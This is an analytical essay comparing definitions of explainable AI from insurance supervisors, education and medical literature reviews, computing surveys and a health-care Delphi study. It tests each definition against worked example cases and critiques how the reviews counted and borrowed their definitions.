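Supervisors have no agreed definition either. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues compare several definitions, including those of the US banking agencies, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). They also draw on the *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025) from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), which has members in more than 200 jurisdictions.

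| Source | What people should understand | Who should understand it |
|---|---|---|
| Owens and colleagues | Key decision pathways, and how inputs relate to predictions | End-users |
| US agencies, jointly | How the AI uses inputs to produce outputs | Not stated |
| US bank examiners' handbook | The AI's decision processes and outcomes | Bank staff |
| OECD | How the system arrived at an outcome | People affected by it |
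| PRA | The workings of the model | Not stated, but in non-technical terms |
| IAIS | How the system makes decisions or predictions | Various stakeholders, at different levels of detail |

The US agencies' joint definition is similar to the part of the insurance definition that covers inputs and predictions. None of the supervisors' definitions, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report them, requires the model to stay accurate or its users to trust it.

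Pérez-Cruz and colleagues define explainability as the extent to which a model's output can be explained to a human, which is circular. They are more helpful on how to apply the idea. A supervisor may have to answer the question of whether a model is explainable with "yes, to a certain extent", and the acceptable extent depends on the context and on what the supervisor needs. The Swiss banking-law site CDBF gives the example of internal chatbots, which need less transparency than systems that directly affect customers.

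For models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest limiting complex AI to certain kinds of risk, or setting a floor below which the model can't reduce the requirement. A floor limits the damage from a mistake that nobody understands, but it doesn't make the model more explainable, and they don't claim that it does.

Under existing rules on models, a model that nobody can explain will probably get a high risk rating. That brings stricter requirements, many of which rely on somebody understanding the model. These requirements are even harder to meet when the model is bought from another company. In a survey by UK regulators, half of the firms that responded said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from outside suppliers.

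Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also warn that post hoc explanations can be unstable, since a small change in the input may produce a very different explanation. Even a stable and accurate attribution can lose its meaning when an insurer puts it into plain language. The IAIS gives the example of telling a customer that her driving history had a 40% impact on her premium, the type of vehicle 30% and her location 20%. The customer can easily read this, but she can't tell from it whether her driving history raised or lowered her premium.

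The note in case B starts from an average premium of £600, adds £140 for age and £90 for postcode, and subtracts £30 for low mileage to reach £800. If the insurer converts the sizes of these amounts into percentages, age has an impact of about 54%, postcode 35% and mileage 12%. A customer with all three signs reversed would pay £600 − £140 − £90 + £30 = £400 and receive the same percentages. Both customers could see from the percentages which facts mattered most, but not whether their age had raised or lowered their premium.

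## Definitions collected by reviews in education and medicine

Owens and colleagues wrote a definition for the insurance industry, but a review can also collect the definitions a sector's researchers already use. In *Systematic Literature Review*, Altukhi and Pradhan (2025) did this for education, where researchers use AI to predict outcomes such as exam results and dropout. They found 15 definitions of XAI and 62 challenges facing it, and concluded that the lack of a standard definition causes confusion.

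### How the education review chose its studies

Altukhi and Pradhan searched three databases (IEEE, Scopus and ACM) for work published between January 2020 and August 2023 and found 2,690 records. A Python script discarded 2,473 of them because their titles lacked key terms such as "Explainable" or "XAI". Reading the abstracts eliminated another 189, and reading the full texts eliminated nine, which left 19 studies.

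The review reports 236 abstracts, but 2,690 − 2,473 = 217. The correct number is probably 217, because 217 − 189 = 28, the number of full texts Altukhi and Pradhan say they read, and 28 − 9 = 19. The error doesn't affect the definitions.

The title filter matters more. Suppose a researcher builds a short decision tree that shows teachers why a student is likely to drop out, and her article's title calls it "a simple early-warning rule". The script would probably discard the article, although her tree is as easy to follow as the motor insurer's in case A. The review can therefore show how education researchers use the term "XAI", but not how much they do to make AI understandable.

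Some of the definitions also have little obvious connection with education. The review's criteria called for primary research on XAI in an educational setting, but two of the definitions come from papers whose titles do not mention education: a general survey of XAI techniques and a review of affective computing, which deals with systems that recognise or respond to emotions.

### What the 15 definitions mention

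The table below breaks the definitions into parts and keeps the review's numbering. The third column records only whether a definition mentions transparency, trust, accountability or ethics.

| No. | What XAI is | Which of the four it mentions | Who should understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Methods | Transparency, trust, accountability, ethics | Not stated |
| 2 | A field of research | None | Not stated |
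| 3 | Methods and techniques | None | Human experts |
| 4 | An ability of machines | None | Humans |
| 5 | Methods and techniques | None | Human experts |
| 6 | Tools and techniques | Transparency | Not stated |
| 7 | Techniques and methods | Transparency | Not stated |
| 8 | An ability of an AI system | Transparency, trust, accountability | Not stated |
| 9 | A movement | Transparency, trust | Not stated |
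| 10 | Techniques and methods | None | Human experts |
| 11 | A type of AI | Transparency | Not stated |
| 12 | The development of AI systems | None | Not stated |
| 13 | An approach to developing models | None | Humans |
| 14 | A technique | None | Not stated |
| 15 | AI systems and algorithms | Transparency | Not stated |

Seven definitions mention transparency, three mention trust, two mention accountability and one mentions ethics. Eight mention none of these.

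In five of the seven definitions, the AI or its decision-making should be transparent, while in definitions 1 and 8 the explanations should be. A transparent explanation is presumably just a clear one, which an insurer could give while keeping its model secret.

None of the 15 definitions makes trust a condition of success, whereas Emamirad and colleagues do, so counting the mentions of trust overstates its role. Definition 1 gives trust as the purpose of the methods, and definition 9 gives it as a topic that the movement addresses. Definition 8 says what XAI is and then adds that this is crucial for building trust, so a system could fit that definition even if its explanations made people trust it less.

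Seven definitions call XAI a set of methods, techniques or tools. Four refer to AI systems or to something they can do. The other four describe a field, a movement or the work of developing AI, although "an approach to developing AI models" could also count as a method. To decide whether a particular system was explainable, a school inspector would have to adapt any of these definitions except the four about systems.

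Ten definitions don't specify who should understand, and none specifies students, teachers or parents. None requires an explanation to be accurate, so the false reason in case D would satisfy several of them, unless "explain" itself rules out false explanations.

Altukhi and Pradhan sort the definitions in a similar way, but sometimes read ideas into them that aren't in the wording. They take the definitions of XAI as a field and as a movement to be about ethical practice and the responsible use of AI, though neither mentions ethics. Only definition 1 mentions ethics, and they group it with the technical ones.

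### Borrowed definitions

Only definition 14 is specific to education. It defines XAI as a technique for analysing how an individual student learns, finding the factors that matter and deriving rules that predict the student's results. It comes from a study of assessment in online education and seems to describe what that study used XAI for. It is far too narrow as a definition because it excludes XAI in other sectors, such as insurance and medicine. It also leaves out understanding, so a statistician who derived the rules without showing them to anyone would still be doing XAI.

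An insurer could use any of the other 14 definitions without changing a word. Definitions 3, 5 and 10 all describe XAI, with slight differences in wording, as methods and techniques for applying AI "such that human experts can understand the results of the solution". Analytics India Magazine's *What Makes Explainable AI So Difficult*, an article about AI in general, contains nearly the same sentence as definition 5. The match doesn't show who copied whom, and all four may have taken the sentence from somewhere else.

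Definition 9, which refers to a movement, initiatives and actions concerning transparency and trust, also closely resembles a description from outside education. Prentzas and colleagues, writing about medicine, say that the literature associates explainability with "initiatives and efforts" to deal with opaque systems and concerns about trust.

Education researchers can reasonably borrow a definition if "explainable" means the same thing in schools as in banks. But a borrowed definition may contain a choice that suits its new field badly, and "human experts" is such a choice. If a data scientist understands why the model flagged a student, the definition is satisfied, even if the student's teacher has no idea. The forty-page specialist report in case E would also count as XAI. Yet Altukhi and Pradhan report that education researchers want explanations that teachers, students and administrators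 can use without technical training.

Copying also distorts the counts. Whether most definitions in education mention transparency depends on how similar two definitions must be to count as one. Altukhi and Pradhan describe all 15 definitions as distinct, and 7 of the 15 mention transparency, just under half. If the three "human experts" definitions count as one, the figure is 7 of 13, just over half. Definitions 6 and 7 are also very similar, since both describe techniques for making models and their decisions transparent and interpretable. Merging them as well gives 6 of 12, exactly half.

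The review covers the issues special to education in its list of challenges instead. Schools hold sensitive data about students, and extra help for those at risk of dropping out has to be fair. Relying too much on AI could reduce the role of human teachers. Teachers should also treat predictions with caution, because a model may not include everything that affects a student's work. These points could help fill in the relational definition of Chazette and colleagues. For example, the addressee might be a teacher with no training in statistics, and the context might be her decision whether to offer a student extra lessons.

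Altukhi and Pradhan sorted the 62 challenges into seven categories. A challenge can belong to more than one, so the category totals add up to 105:

| Category | Challenges |
|---|---|
| Explainability | 23 |
| Ethical | 20 |
| Technical | 19 |
| Human-computer interaction | 17 |
| Trustworthiness | 13 |
| Policy and guidelines | 9 |
| Other | 4 |

The review sorted partly by keyword, and "transparency" is a keyword for explainability, ethics and trustworthiness. A single complaint about transparency can therefore count three times. The review concludes that these areas overlap, but some of that overlap comes from the sorting.

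### Medical reviews that count methods

Most of the medical reviews classify techniques and don't compare definitions. Owens and colleagues took their five families of XAI methods from a review by Payrovnaziri and others, *Explainable artificial intelligence models using real-world electronic health record data* (2020). That review covers 42 articles published between January 2009 and May 2019. The largest family, knowledge distillation and rule extraction, had 13 articles, and the smallest, feature interaction and importance, had five.

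The article counts for the five families add up to 42, so every article belongs to one. This is reasonable because the reviewers were looking for XAI models. The insurance review applied the same families to articles about AI in general, and so counted ordinary ensembles as XAI. Borrowing a classification can therefore cause the same kind of problem as borrowing a definition.

Later reviews have continued in this way. In *The application of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in electronic health record research*, Caterson, Lewin and Williamson (2024) assess how 76 publications, selected from 3,220, applied XAI methods to health records. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* sorts 70 studies by medical field, type of model and method. Cancer is the most common field, with 28 studies. *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* examines 62 studies under seven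 headings, none of which is about definitions.

These reviews still depend on some idea of what XAI is, because someone had to decide which studies to include, but readers have to infer that idea from the results. For example, *Explainable artificial intelligence models using real-world electronic health record data* has a category for attention mechanisms, so its notion of XAI must be broad enough to include them, although many researchers doubt that attention explains a model's output.

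*The Role of Explainable AI in Revolutionizing Human Health Monitoring* (2024) leaves unclear whether qualities such as accountability are goals of XAI or part of what makes a system explainable. It first defines XAI as systems and techniques that give clear explanations of their decisions, and names transparency, trustworthiness and accountability as its goals. It then lists transparency, interpretability, accountability and trust as "key aspects" of XAI. If a heart monitor explains its alarms well but the hospital has put nobody in charge of it, the monitor meets the definition but may lack one of the key aspects.

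### Two definitions from medical reviews

Prentzas and colleagues, who collected 198 articles on medical decision support, define XAI as AI whose predictions come with explanations that humans can understand. People should be able to use these explanations to form a line of reasoning that "explains/justifies" how the model decides.

Robbins's chess player shows that the two things joined by the slash are different. The definition also requires explanations to accompany the predictions, so it is doubtful whether the short tree in case A qualifies, as it was under some of the general definitions.

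The definition doesn't appear to come from the 198 articles. Prentzas and colleagues state it before they present their results, after discussing general works on XAI. In one of these works, Doran and others argue that truly explainable AI should give the user a line of reasoning from input to output. The definition also has no medical content. Its audience is "humans", although the review concentrates on what physicians need.

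Elsewhere in their review, they give an example more closely tied to medicine, a system that predicts strokes from ultrasound images of the carotid artery in the neck. When it predicts a stroke, it gives the reasons for that prediction, the reasons for predicting no stroke, and the reasons for preferring the first set to the second. A radiologist who is inclined to disagree can then see how the system handled the evidence for her view. Their definition doesn't require this comparison, so an explanation that gave only the reasons for the prediction would satisfy it.

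Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, decided against a systematic review, because they felt that the field's varied and often ill-defined terms ruled out a focused search. They selected influential papers instead. They call an AI system explainable if the model that makes the predictions is intrinsically interpretable, or if an interpretable and faithful explanation accompanies it. They then divide each requirement in two:

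- An interpretable explanation is clear, meaning that it gives a single rationale which stays similar for similar cases, and parsimonious, meaning that it is not too complex.
- A faithful explanation is complete, meaning that it contains enough information to compute the model's output for a given input, and sound, meaning that it is true to the model.

This definition handles most of the five cases well. The short tree in case A is explainable because it is its own explanation, and that explanation can't differ from the model. The published network in case C is not interpretable and has no explanation attached. The false reason in case D is not sound. The specialist report in case E is too complex for a customer but might suit an auditor, and Markus and colleagues accept that their terms depend on the user.

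The feature attributions in case B are harder to classify. A customer can add up the amounts in her note to get her premium, but she can't work out what the model would charge if she were ten years older. Markus and colleagues accept that attributions do not explain a model completely, so their definition, read strictly, excludes them. Yet they count them as XAI methods and say that attributions help busy clinicians compare a model's reasons with what they already know. The definition would work better if it treated completeness as a matter of degree.

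There is a good medical reason for requiring explanations to be faithful to the model. In one study, a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia had learned to treat asthma as lowering a patient's risk. The researchers could read the model, so they recognised the mistake and corrected it. An explanation that sounded medically sensible but left out asthma would have hidden the problem.

Markus and colleagues leave trust and accountability out of their definition. They treat trustworthy AI as a larger goal that explainability may serve, and say that the benefits of explainability still need to be proven in practice. They also describe the field as trying to explain models while keeping predictive performance high, but unlike Owens and colleagues, they don't include this in their definition.

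Markus and colleagues also borrow their definition. Its pairing of interpretability with fidelity comes from Gilpin and others, who were writing about AI in general and called the second property "completeness". But Markus and colleagues name their source, change the term, explain why they think faithfulness is essential, and reject some alternatives. For example, they object that definitions based on understandability don't make clear what "understandable" means. Readers can check each of these choices, which they can't do when a definition is an unexplained sentence in an introduction.

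### Definitions in computing research

Researchers in computing have also relied on general definitions. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Internet of Things*, Kök, Okay and colleagues (2022) surveyed XAI for networks of connected devices such as sensors and drones. They define eight related terms, all drawn from general works. They define explainability, for example, as the ability to provide information about a model's inner workings. By that definition, the published network in case C would be explainable, since its weights are information about its inner workings.

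Mohammadkhani, Bommi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering*, reviewed 24 studies of tools such as those that predict which code contains bugs. They distinguished interpretability, which concerns how inputs lead to outputs, from explainability, which concerns a model's internal logic. They then ignored the distinction because many of the studies they wanted to find use the words interchangeably. Prentzas and colleagues noticed the same confusion but searched only for words beginning with "explainab", which can produce a different set of studies.

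Zhang and colleagues looked more directly at definitions in their 2025 survey of interactive information systems, such as search engines and recommendation services. One of their three research questions is how studies define explainability, and they organise the answers from 100 articles into five dimensions. They also include older systems that have little to do with machine learning, such as warnings that explain why an email looks like a scam. A definition that covers only AI would therefore leave out part of what these researchers study.

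An earlier classification sorts explanations by scope, approach, format and goal, where the goal is the question that the explanation answers. A student flagged by a model might ask why it flagged her, why it did not flag a classmate with similar marks, what would have happened if she had attended more lessons, or how to get the flag removed. Many of the 15 definitions in education refer only to explaining decisions, without specifying which of these questions the system must be able to answer. Grouping definitions by dimensions reveals such omissions better than counting how often a word appears.

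### What counting definitions can show

Counting definitions gives good evidence of how people use a term. In the education review, 12 of the 15 definitions don't mention trust, which is evidence against the claim that researchers generally understand XAI as AI that people trust. However, the sample is small and comes only from papers published between 2021 and 2023. The definitions also mostly record what researchers wrote, rather than what teachers or students mean. Altukhi and Pradhan themselves expect the definitions to change.

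A count can also reveal gaps, but deciding which of them are faults requires an argument about what the definition is for. Only one of the 15 definitions mentions ethics, and none mentions accuracy. Altukhi and Pradhan observe that no single definition covers every facet of XAI, and present this as part of the problem. Omitting ethics is an advantage, because an accurate account of an unfair model is still an explanation, but omitting accuracy is a fault, because the false reason in case D then counts as one too.

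A count also cannot show which usage is right. Many people once classed whales as fish, but that was no reason for biologists to keep doing so. A definition of XAI may be popular because it is good, or because it was easy to find and copy.

Counting also gives a sentence copied into an introduction the same weight as a definition someone worked out and defended. The phrase "human experts" in the three papers may not have been meant to exclude teachers, and the only way to find out is to ask the people who wrote them.

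## A definition built from expert opinion in health care

In a Delphi study, the organisers send a questionnaire to a panel of anonymous experts, analyse the answers and use them to write the next questionnaire. The panel sees the results of each round before the next one, so people can change their minds without arguing with a more forceful colleague. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* traces the technique to the US military in the 1950s. It also warns that researchers have no agreed definition of "consensus", so they should decide how much agreement they need before they start.

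Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI*, published in *AI and Ethics* in 2025, used a two-round Delphi study to ask what an explanation is in health AI and what makes one good. The study defines "explanation" rather than "explainable AI", so anyone who wants to classify systems has to add a step, such as calling a system explainable if it comes with an explanation in this sense.

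### The search and the panel

Kyrimi and colleagues first searched for papers that mentioned explainable AI together with a word such as "definition", "criteria" or "attribute". They found 1,052 papers in English published since 2018, the year the GDPR took effect, and reviewed 61 of them. They excluded papers that only repeated a definition published elsewhere, which should have removed many of the copied definitions that distort the counts in education. They call this a scoping review rather than a formal literature review, and they used it to write the first questionnaire.

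They then invited 135 people from three groups: health professionals, AI developers, and theorists such as psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. Of these, 39 took part. The first round had 25 participants and the second had 32, with 18 people answering both. Health professionals and developers were almost equally represented, and there were fewer theorists. Most participants had worked on XAI for two to six years.

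The paper credits an expert group whose members work in places such as a liver unit, a physiotherapy department and a department of military surgery. Few of them would have appeared in a review of XAI definitions. But the organisers also invited researchers whose papers they had found, and the group includes Tim Miller and Stefan Buijsman, who have both written about what an explanation is. The group's opinions are therefore not entirely independent of the literature.

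### How the definition changed

For the first round, Kyrimi and colleagues cut published definitions into fragments that described what kind of thing an explanation is, what explaining is meant to do, or what an explanation is for. Participants rated their agreement with each fragment from 1 to 7. Many found this difficult, and objected that it was wrong to assume a single definition when an explanation depends on who needs it and why.

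The second round produced a more abstract definition, in which an explanation is "an output that assists the user to achieve his/her purpose". The user could be a doctor, patient, lawyer or regulator, and the purpose could be to debug the model, check it for bias or trust its recommendation more. The output could be a counterfactual statement or a list of relevant inputs. Like the relational definition by Chazette and colleagues, this one has variables whose values depend on the application.

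The abstract version did better, with 22 of the 32 participants (69%) rating their agreement at 5 or 6, though a definition that says less is easier to agree with. One participant complained that it didn't distinguish an explanation from a prediction. For example, the motor insurer's £800 quote would count as an explanation under this definition, because it is an output that helps the customer compare insurers. Other participants wanted the definition to mention where the output comes from, or to focus more on how the AI reached its result and less on what the user might do next.

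Kyrimi and colleagues looked for recurring keywords in these comments and used them to write the final definition. It describes an explanation as "a tool intended to assist a user with insights" about the function of an AI model designed for a specific purpose and the reason for a particular output.

The panel doesn't appear to have voted on this wording. Kyrimi and colleagues report no third round, and the 69% refers to the version that the final definition replaced. Citing the final definition as one that experts agreed on would therefore be wrong. Queen Mary University of London's *Explainable AI to ensure trust in clinical Decision Support Systems*, which describes the project behind the study, more cautiously presents the definition as a proposal that draws on expert input.

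Researchers often edit statements after the last round of a Delphi study. *Changes Made After the Last Delphi Survey Round*, a supplement to another study on medical AI, shows the original statements beside the final ones, with a reason for each change. One statement about shared responsibility, for example, gained a list of the stakeholders it referred to, but Kyrimi and colleagues changed much more than that.

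Some of their changes also conflict with what participants had told them. The panel's main point was that explanations depend on the purpose of the person asking. The final definition mentions a purpose, but the accompanying table explains it as the model's purpose. The insurer's model exists to price policies, whether a customer or a programmer asks about it. Kyrimi and colleagues compare their definition with Saeed and Omlin's, which refers to insights, an audience and a need, but theirs leaves out the audience's need.

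The meaning of "user" has also changed. In round two it included patients, lawyers and regulators, but in the table it now means someone who operates the AI, and a shorter alternative definition uses the word "operator". This excludes patients, who don't operate the hospital's software, and customers, who don't operate the insurer's pricing model. The exclusion is probably accidental, because elsewhere the study uses an explanation given to a patient about their treatment as an example.

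The final definition includes neither trust nor accountability. The absence of trust is a little surprising, because the project's aim was "to ensure trust". Trust was only one of the possible purposes listed in round two, and it isn't among the attributes of a good explanation either.

### The definition applied to the insurer

The feature attributions in case B give a customer some insight into why she got her price, but little into how the model works in general. Case B therefore fails if an explanation has to give insights into both the model's function and the particular output, as the word "and" suggests. One of Kyrimi and colleagues' own examples in round two was a list of relevant inputs, so they can hardly have meant to require both, and "or" would have been clearer.

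Case D, the fluent but false reason, is harder to classify. The insurer may sincerely intend its language model to assist customers, which satisfies "intended to assist". A false statement is not usually considered an insight, which would exclude case D. But according to the table, "insights" means information tailored to the user, and false information can also be tailored.

Kyrimi and colleagues treat faithfulness as an attribute of a good explanation, so they could call a false reason a bad explanation rather than no explanation. This matches ordinary English, and is a problem only if somebody uses the definition without the list of attributes. A hospital with a duty to "provide an explanation" might then claim that a false one is enough, so a rule based on this definition would have to require faithfulness separately.

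The word "tool", which is defined in the table as an additional component or an extension of the AI, is also a problem. The short decision tree in case A has no additional component, since customers can read the tree itself. Taken literally, the definition therefore implies that the easiest model to understand has no explanation.

The wording seems to come from a participant who wrote that an explanation is "often" an additional output or an extension. Kyrimi and colleagues dropped "often", which turned a remark about typical cases into a general condition. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, avoids this mistake in *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*. It tells organisations to explain an inherently interpretable model by examining the model's own logic, and mentions supplementary tools for black boxes. The alternative definition by Kyrimi and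 colleagues replaces "a tool" with "a means", which is better because a printed copy of the tree can be a means of understanding it without being an extra part of the system.

### What the panel wanted from an explanation

The first questionnaire also listed 21 attributes of a good explanation. Kyrimi and colleagues kept the 17 that more than 70% of participants rated 5, 6 or 7 for importance, and added one that participants suggested. In the second round, an attribute counted as "important and critical" if at least 80% of participants gave it one of those ratings, and as "desirable but not essential" if between 60% and 80% did. Nine attributes fell into each category.

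| Attribute | Rated 5 to 7 by | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| **Important and critical** | | |
| Purpose aware | 97% | Suits the purpose for which someone wants it |
| Comprehensible | 94% | Is clear to users |
| Informative | 94% | Closes the gap in the user's knowledge |
| User aware | 91% | Suits the user's needs and abilities |
| Domain aware | 91% | Uses the terms of the field |
| Communicates uncertainty | 91% | Explains how certain the prediction is |
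| Context aware | 88% | Is relevant to the decision at hand |
| Faithful | 84% | Matches how the AI turns inputs into outputs |
| Objective | 81% | Leaves little room for subjective interpretation |
| **Desirable but not essential** | | |
| Selected | 75% to 80% | Is specific and omits part of the full cause |
| Robust | 75% | Withstands small input changes that don't alter the output |
| Interactive | 75% | Is part of a conversation with the user |
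| Causal | 72% | Gives relevant causal information |
| Transparent | 72% | Helps the user follow the system's logic and perhaps notice errors |
| Contrastive | 72% | Answers "why x and not y?" |
| Evaluative | 66% | Gives evidence for or against the user's judgement |
| Time aware | 66% | Suits the time the user has |
| Counterfactual | 66% | Answers "what would happen if?" |

The boundary between the two categories depends on very few people. Of the 32 participants, 23 (72%) considered transparency important, three fewer than the 26 required, while objectivity got exactly 26. The panel wasn't a random sample of experts, but even if it had been, the share of all experts who consider transparency important could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 84%.

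This study also uses "transparency" in a special sense, to mean a property of an explanation that helps someone follow the system's underlying logic. The study didn't ask the panel whether developers should publish their models, so the panel's rating of transparency doesn't show that experts consider openness optional.

The rating also conflicts with the final definition, which makes insights into how the model works part of an explanation, so helping people follow the model's logic can't be an extra. Kyrimi and colleagues could resolve this by requiring insights into either the model or the output, which would also make the definition cover case B.

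There is a good argument for rating transparency higher in medicine. *Critical Engagement* (Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu, 2025) defends transparency because it lets clinicians engage critically with a model. Faithful explanations only partly allow this. A faithful explanation of one patient's score from the pneumonia model that misjudged asthma would reveal the mistake only if that patient had asthma. A doctor who could follow the model's overall logic might find the mistake before any such patient arrived.

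A rating of "desirable" partly reflects how hard an attribute is to achieve. Many developers on the panel said that causal explanations aren't always feasible, especially for models that don't represent causes. Kyrimi and colleagues conclude that causality should count as critical wherever it is possible, although their table puts it in a different category. Participants also said that the importance of several attributes depends on the user and the context. They had already rejected a single definition for all users, but the rating process still required them to give each attribute one rating for everyone.

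Other studies found similar doubts about some kinds of transparency and strong support for others. *Ethical integration of patient-reported outcomes and digital biomarkers in AI healthcare models* reports a Delphi study in which 55 of 63 statements reached at least 80% agreement. The eight that fell short included a proposal to publish information about the databases and statistical methods that developers use to train and validate AI. In *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, a Romanian survey, 87.8% of respondents said they would not trust an AI recommendation if they couldn't verify its reasoning. The survey uses "transparency" broadly, to include telling patients about the AI and keeping its decisions traceable. These results are compatible, because people may well want to check the reasoning behind a recommendation without wanting the training details published.

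Kyrimi and colleagues also showed their panel two medical cases, each with two explanations that differed in complexity and content. Most participants chose the more comprehensible and informative explanation (88% in the first case and 72% in the second). Because the explanations differed in several ways, we can't tell from these choices how much each attribute mattered. The choices also measure only preference, and in the experiments on trust, people's opinions of an AI's help poorly predicted how well they made decisions with it.

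The comments on these cases are more useful than the votes. Participants often wanted to ask the system further questions, although the panel had rated interactivity as only desirable. They also wanted more visual explanations, suggestions for action, and details of the training data and the population the model was meant for, none of which was on the list of adjectives. Seeing an actual explanation evidently made people think of needs that the list had not brought to mind.

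### Who was missing

The panel was small, but not unusually so for a Delphi study. *Multimedia Appendix 1. CREDES Checklist (Conducting and REporting DElphi Studies)*, from another study, gives a recommended range of 15 to 30 participants. The change of membership is a bigger problem. A Delphi study is supposed to let people reconsider their answers, but 14 of the 32 people in round two had not taken part in round one. Greater agreement in round two may partly reflect a different group of people.

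Kyrimi and colleagues acknowledge two gaps. They invited 17 regulators and none replied, and their design didn't include patients at all.

Regulators might have ranked the attributes differently. *Evaluating Explainability*, a paper from the US Food and Drug Administration that doesn't represent its policy, proposes testing explanations of medical images for consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness, in that order. The panel rated robustness, its nearest equivalent to consistency, as only desirable, and didn't list plausibility. Leaving plausibility out seems better, because an accurate explanation of a faulty model may be implausible.

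Patients might have questioned the definition itself. According to *Re-focusing explainability in medicine*, patients and doctors want to understand the risks and benefits of using an AI, and knowing where its data came from and how well it performs would help doctors. The final definition leaves out much of this information because it covers only insights into how the model works and reasons for one output. The absence of patients may also explain the low rating for counterfactual explanations. The Court of Justice suggested that such an explanation could be enough for a person contesting an automated decision, and in health care that person would usually be a patient.

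Including patients brings its own difficulties. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) describes workshops with health professionals, software developers, students and others, including four patient partners. At the start, 13 of the 29 respondents had never come across the idea of AI transparency, yet 25 of the 29 rated it important or very important, so at least nine people gave a high rating to an idea that was new to them. Such ratings reflect approval of a word more than a considered need. Participants then discussed principles and voted on practical solutions, and human review of the AI's output did well at both stages. The organisers present the results as evidence that the method works, not as an estimate of public opinion.

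Some of the Delphi panel's findings recur elsewhere. *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (2026), which combined a survey with interviews, also concludes that no single method of explanation suits everybody, and that people want explanations to be understandable and faithful. However, a health professional in *Stakeholder Perspectives on Trustworthy AI for Parkinson Disease Management* objected to too much tailoring, and wanted standard figures and graphics so that non-neurologists wouldn't have to interpret a different kind of explanation each time.

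Larger groups have reached consensus on broader subjects. *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025) is a guideline for trustworthy medical AI that 117 experts from 50 countries developed over two years. It makes explainability one of six principles, alongside fairness, universality, traceability, usability and robustness. This supports treating explainability as one part of trustworthiness, but experts can agree that a principle matters without agreeing on what it means. The two groups also share at least one member, the computer scientist Ben Glocker. Starke (2025) describes a separate consensus process on what "trust" in medical AI means, which suggests that trust is not simply part of explainability.

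Expert agreement is good evidence that a definition makes sense to the people who would have to use it. The objections in round one were valuable because they came from people who had tried to apply the published definitions and couldn't. Agreement is weaker evidence that a definition classifies cases correctly, since people can accept a sentence without noticing what it implies. *Toward an operational definition of Artificial Intelligence for health care informatics* reports another Delphi study that began by collecting open comments on an existing definition, which at least lets experts raise problems the organisers hadn't thought of. Kyrimi and colleagues could go further in a third round by showing their panel a short decision tree and a fluent but false reason, and asking whether each comes with an explanation.

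## Whether sector definitions can replace or improve a general one

The definitions written for insurance, education and health care contain little that is specific to those sectors, and they misclassify some simple cases. These flaws don't settle whether a sector should have its own definition. Some researchers think every field needs its own, others think one general definition is enough if it allows for different audiences and purposes, and a few doubt that anybody needs a definition.

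### A definition for each field

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that interpretability depends on the domain, so "there cannot be an all-purpose definition". Her best evidence is that people make models readable in different ways. For records in tables, a few rules may be enough. One model she describes uses three rules about age, sex and past offences to predict whether somebody will be arrested within two years. She reports that it is as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts that needs more than 130 facts about each person. Short rules about single pixels would not make an image classifier readable, and for complex domains she suggests models that base their predictions on similar past cases.

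Developers also need someone who knows the field to supply rules that restrict a model. A motor insurer can require that a premium never falls when a driver makes another claim. A college that predicts which students will drop out can require that the predicted risk never falls as absences rise.

However, these different ways of making a model interpretable don't require different meanings of the word. Rudin's own description of an interpretable model is one constrained to be useful to someone or to fit knowledge of the domain. This covers courts, insurers and colleges, and each can decide the details.

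The information people need can also vary as much within a field as between fields. *Explainable AI in healthcare* observes that patients, clinicians and the developers of medical guidelines may need very different information. Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, describe a project that built a tool to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The clinicians wanted to know what data the model used, how its developers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support. They weren't interested in having the tool interpret the cause of the sepsis, because the cause wouldn't change the treatment. A patient who survived sepsis might well want to know the cause. If different needs required different definitions, medicine would need several.

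Recent work on single sectors also tends to produce general requirements. *Closing the trust gap in medical imaging AI* reports a 2026 framework in which explanations should be technically robust, suit the user and fit the clinical task. An insurer could adopt all three by replacing "clinical task" with "pricing task".

### One definition with places to fill

Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, offer a model of how explanations work that could apply in any sector. A method provides information, the information helps a person understand the system, and this understanding affects how far the person gets what they wanted. Context influences how well the last two steps work. From more than 100 publications, they collected 29 things that people want from XAI, such as fairness, safety and scientific insight. They assigned these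 to users, developers, regulators, the organisations that deploy a system and the people it affects. These groups cut across sectors, since doctors, loan officers and judges all count as users.

The list is better evidence of what people hope for than of what explanations achieve, since most of the publications tested nothing. Langer and colleagues also had to assign many of the wishes to groups by common sense.

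Nyrup and Robinson go further and propose a definition. Something, such as a model or a single prediction, is explainable by an explainer S to an audience A to the extent that S can give A the information A needs to reason about it for the purposes that matter in the conversation. This resembles the relational definition by Chazette and colleagues, but it explicitly includes the purpose. It also gives a fuller account of understanding, which depends on that purpose. If Mo says that he understands his fridge, he may mean only that he can keep food fresh in it. When it breaks, he says that he doesn't understand it, because the purpose is now to repair it.

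Nyrup and Robinson apply the definition to a model used at a hospital in Beijing, which predicts whether patients with brain injuries will recover consciousness within 12 months. The model is a linear formula with nine inputs from brain scans and clinical records, and its developers call it interpretable. Nyrup and Robinson agree that it is interpretable for researchers who want to compare it with other studies of the brain. They treat a hospital's decision to deploy the model and a doctor's reasoning about a patient as separate purposes, each with its own requirements.

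Sector knowledge still matters under a general definition. In another of their examples, a model predicts congestion at a junction from activity in one patch of a traffic camera's picture. If the patch shows a turn-off leading to the junction, a traffic engineer can see why it matters and can predict that the model will fail when roadworks divert the traffic. If it shows a car park across the city, everyone can see what it is, but nobody knows why it helps predict congestion. The rule is equally simple in both cases, but what people know about traffic explains only the first.

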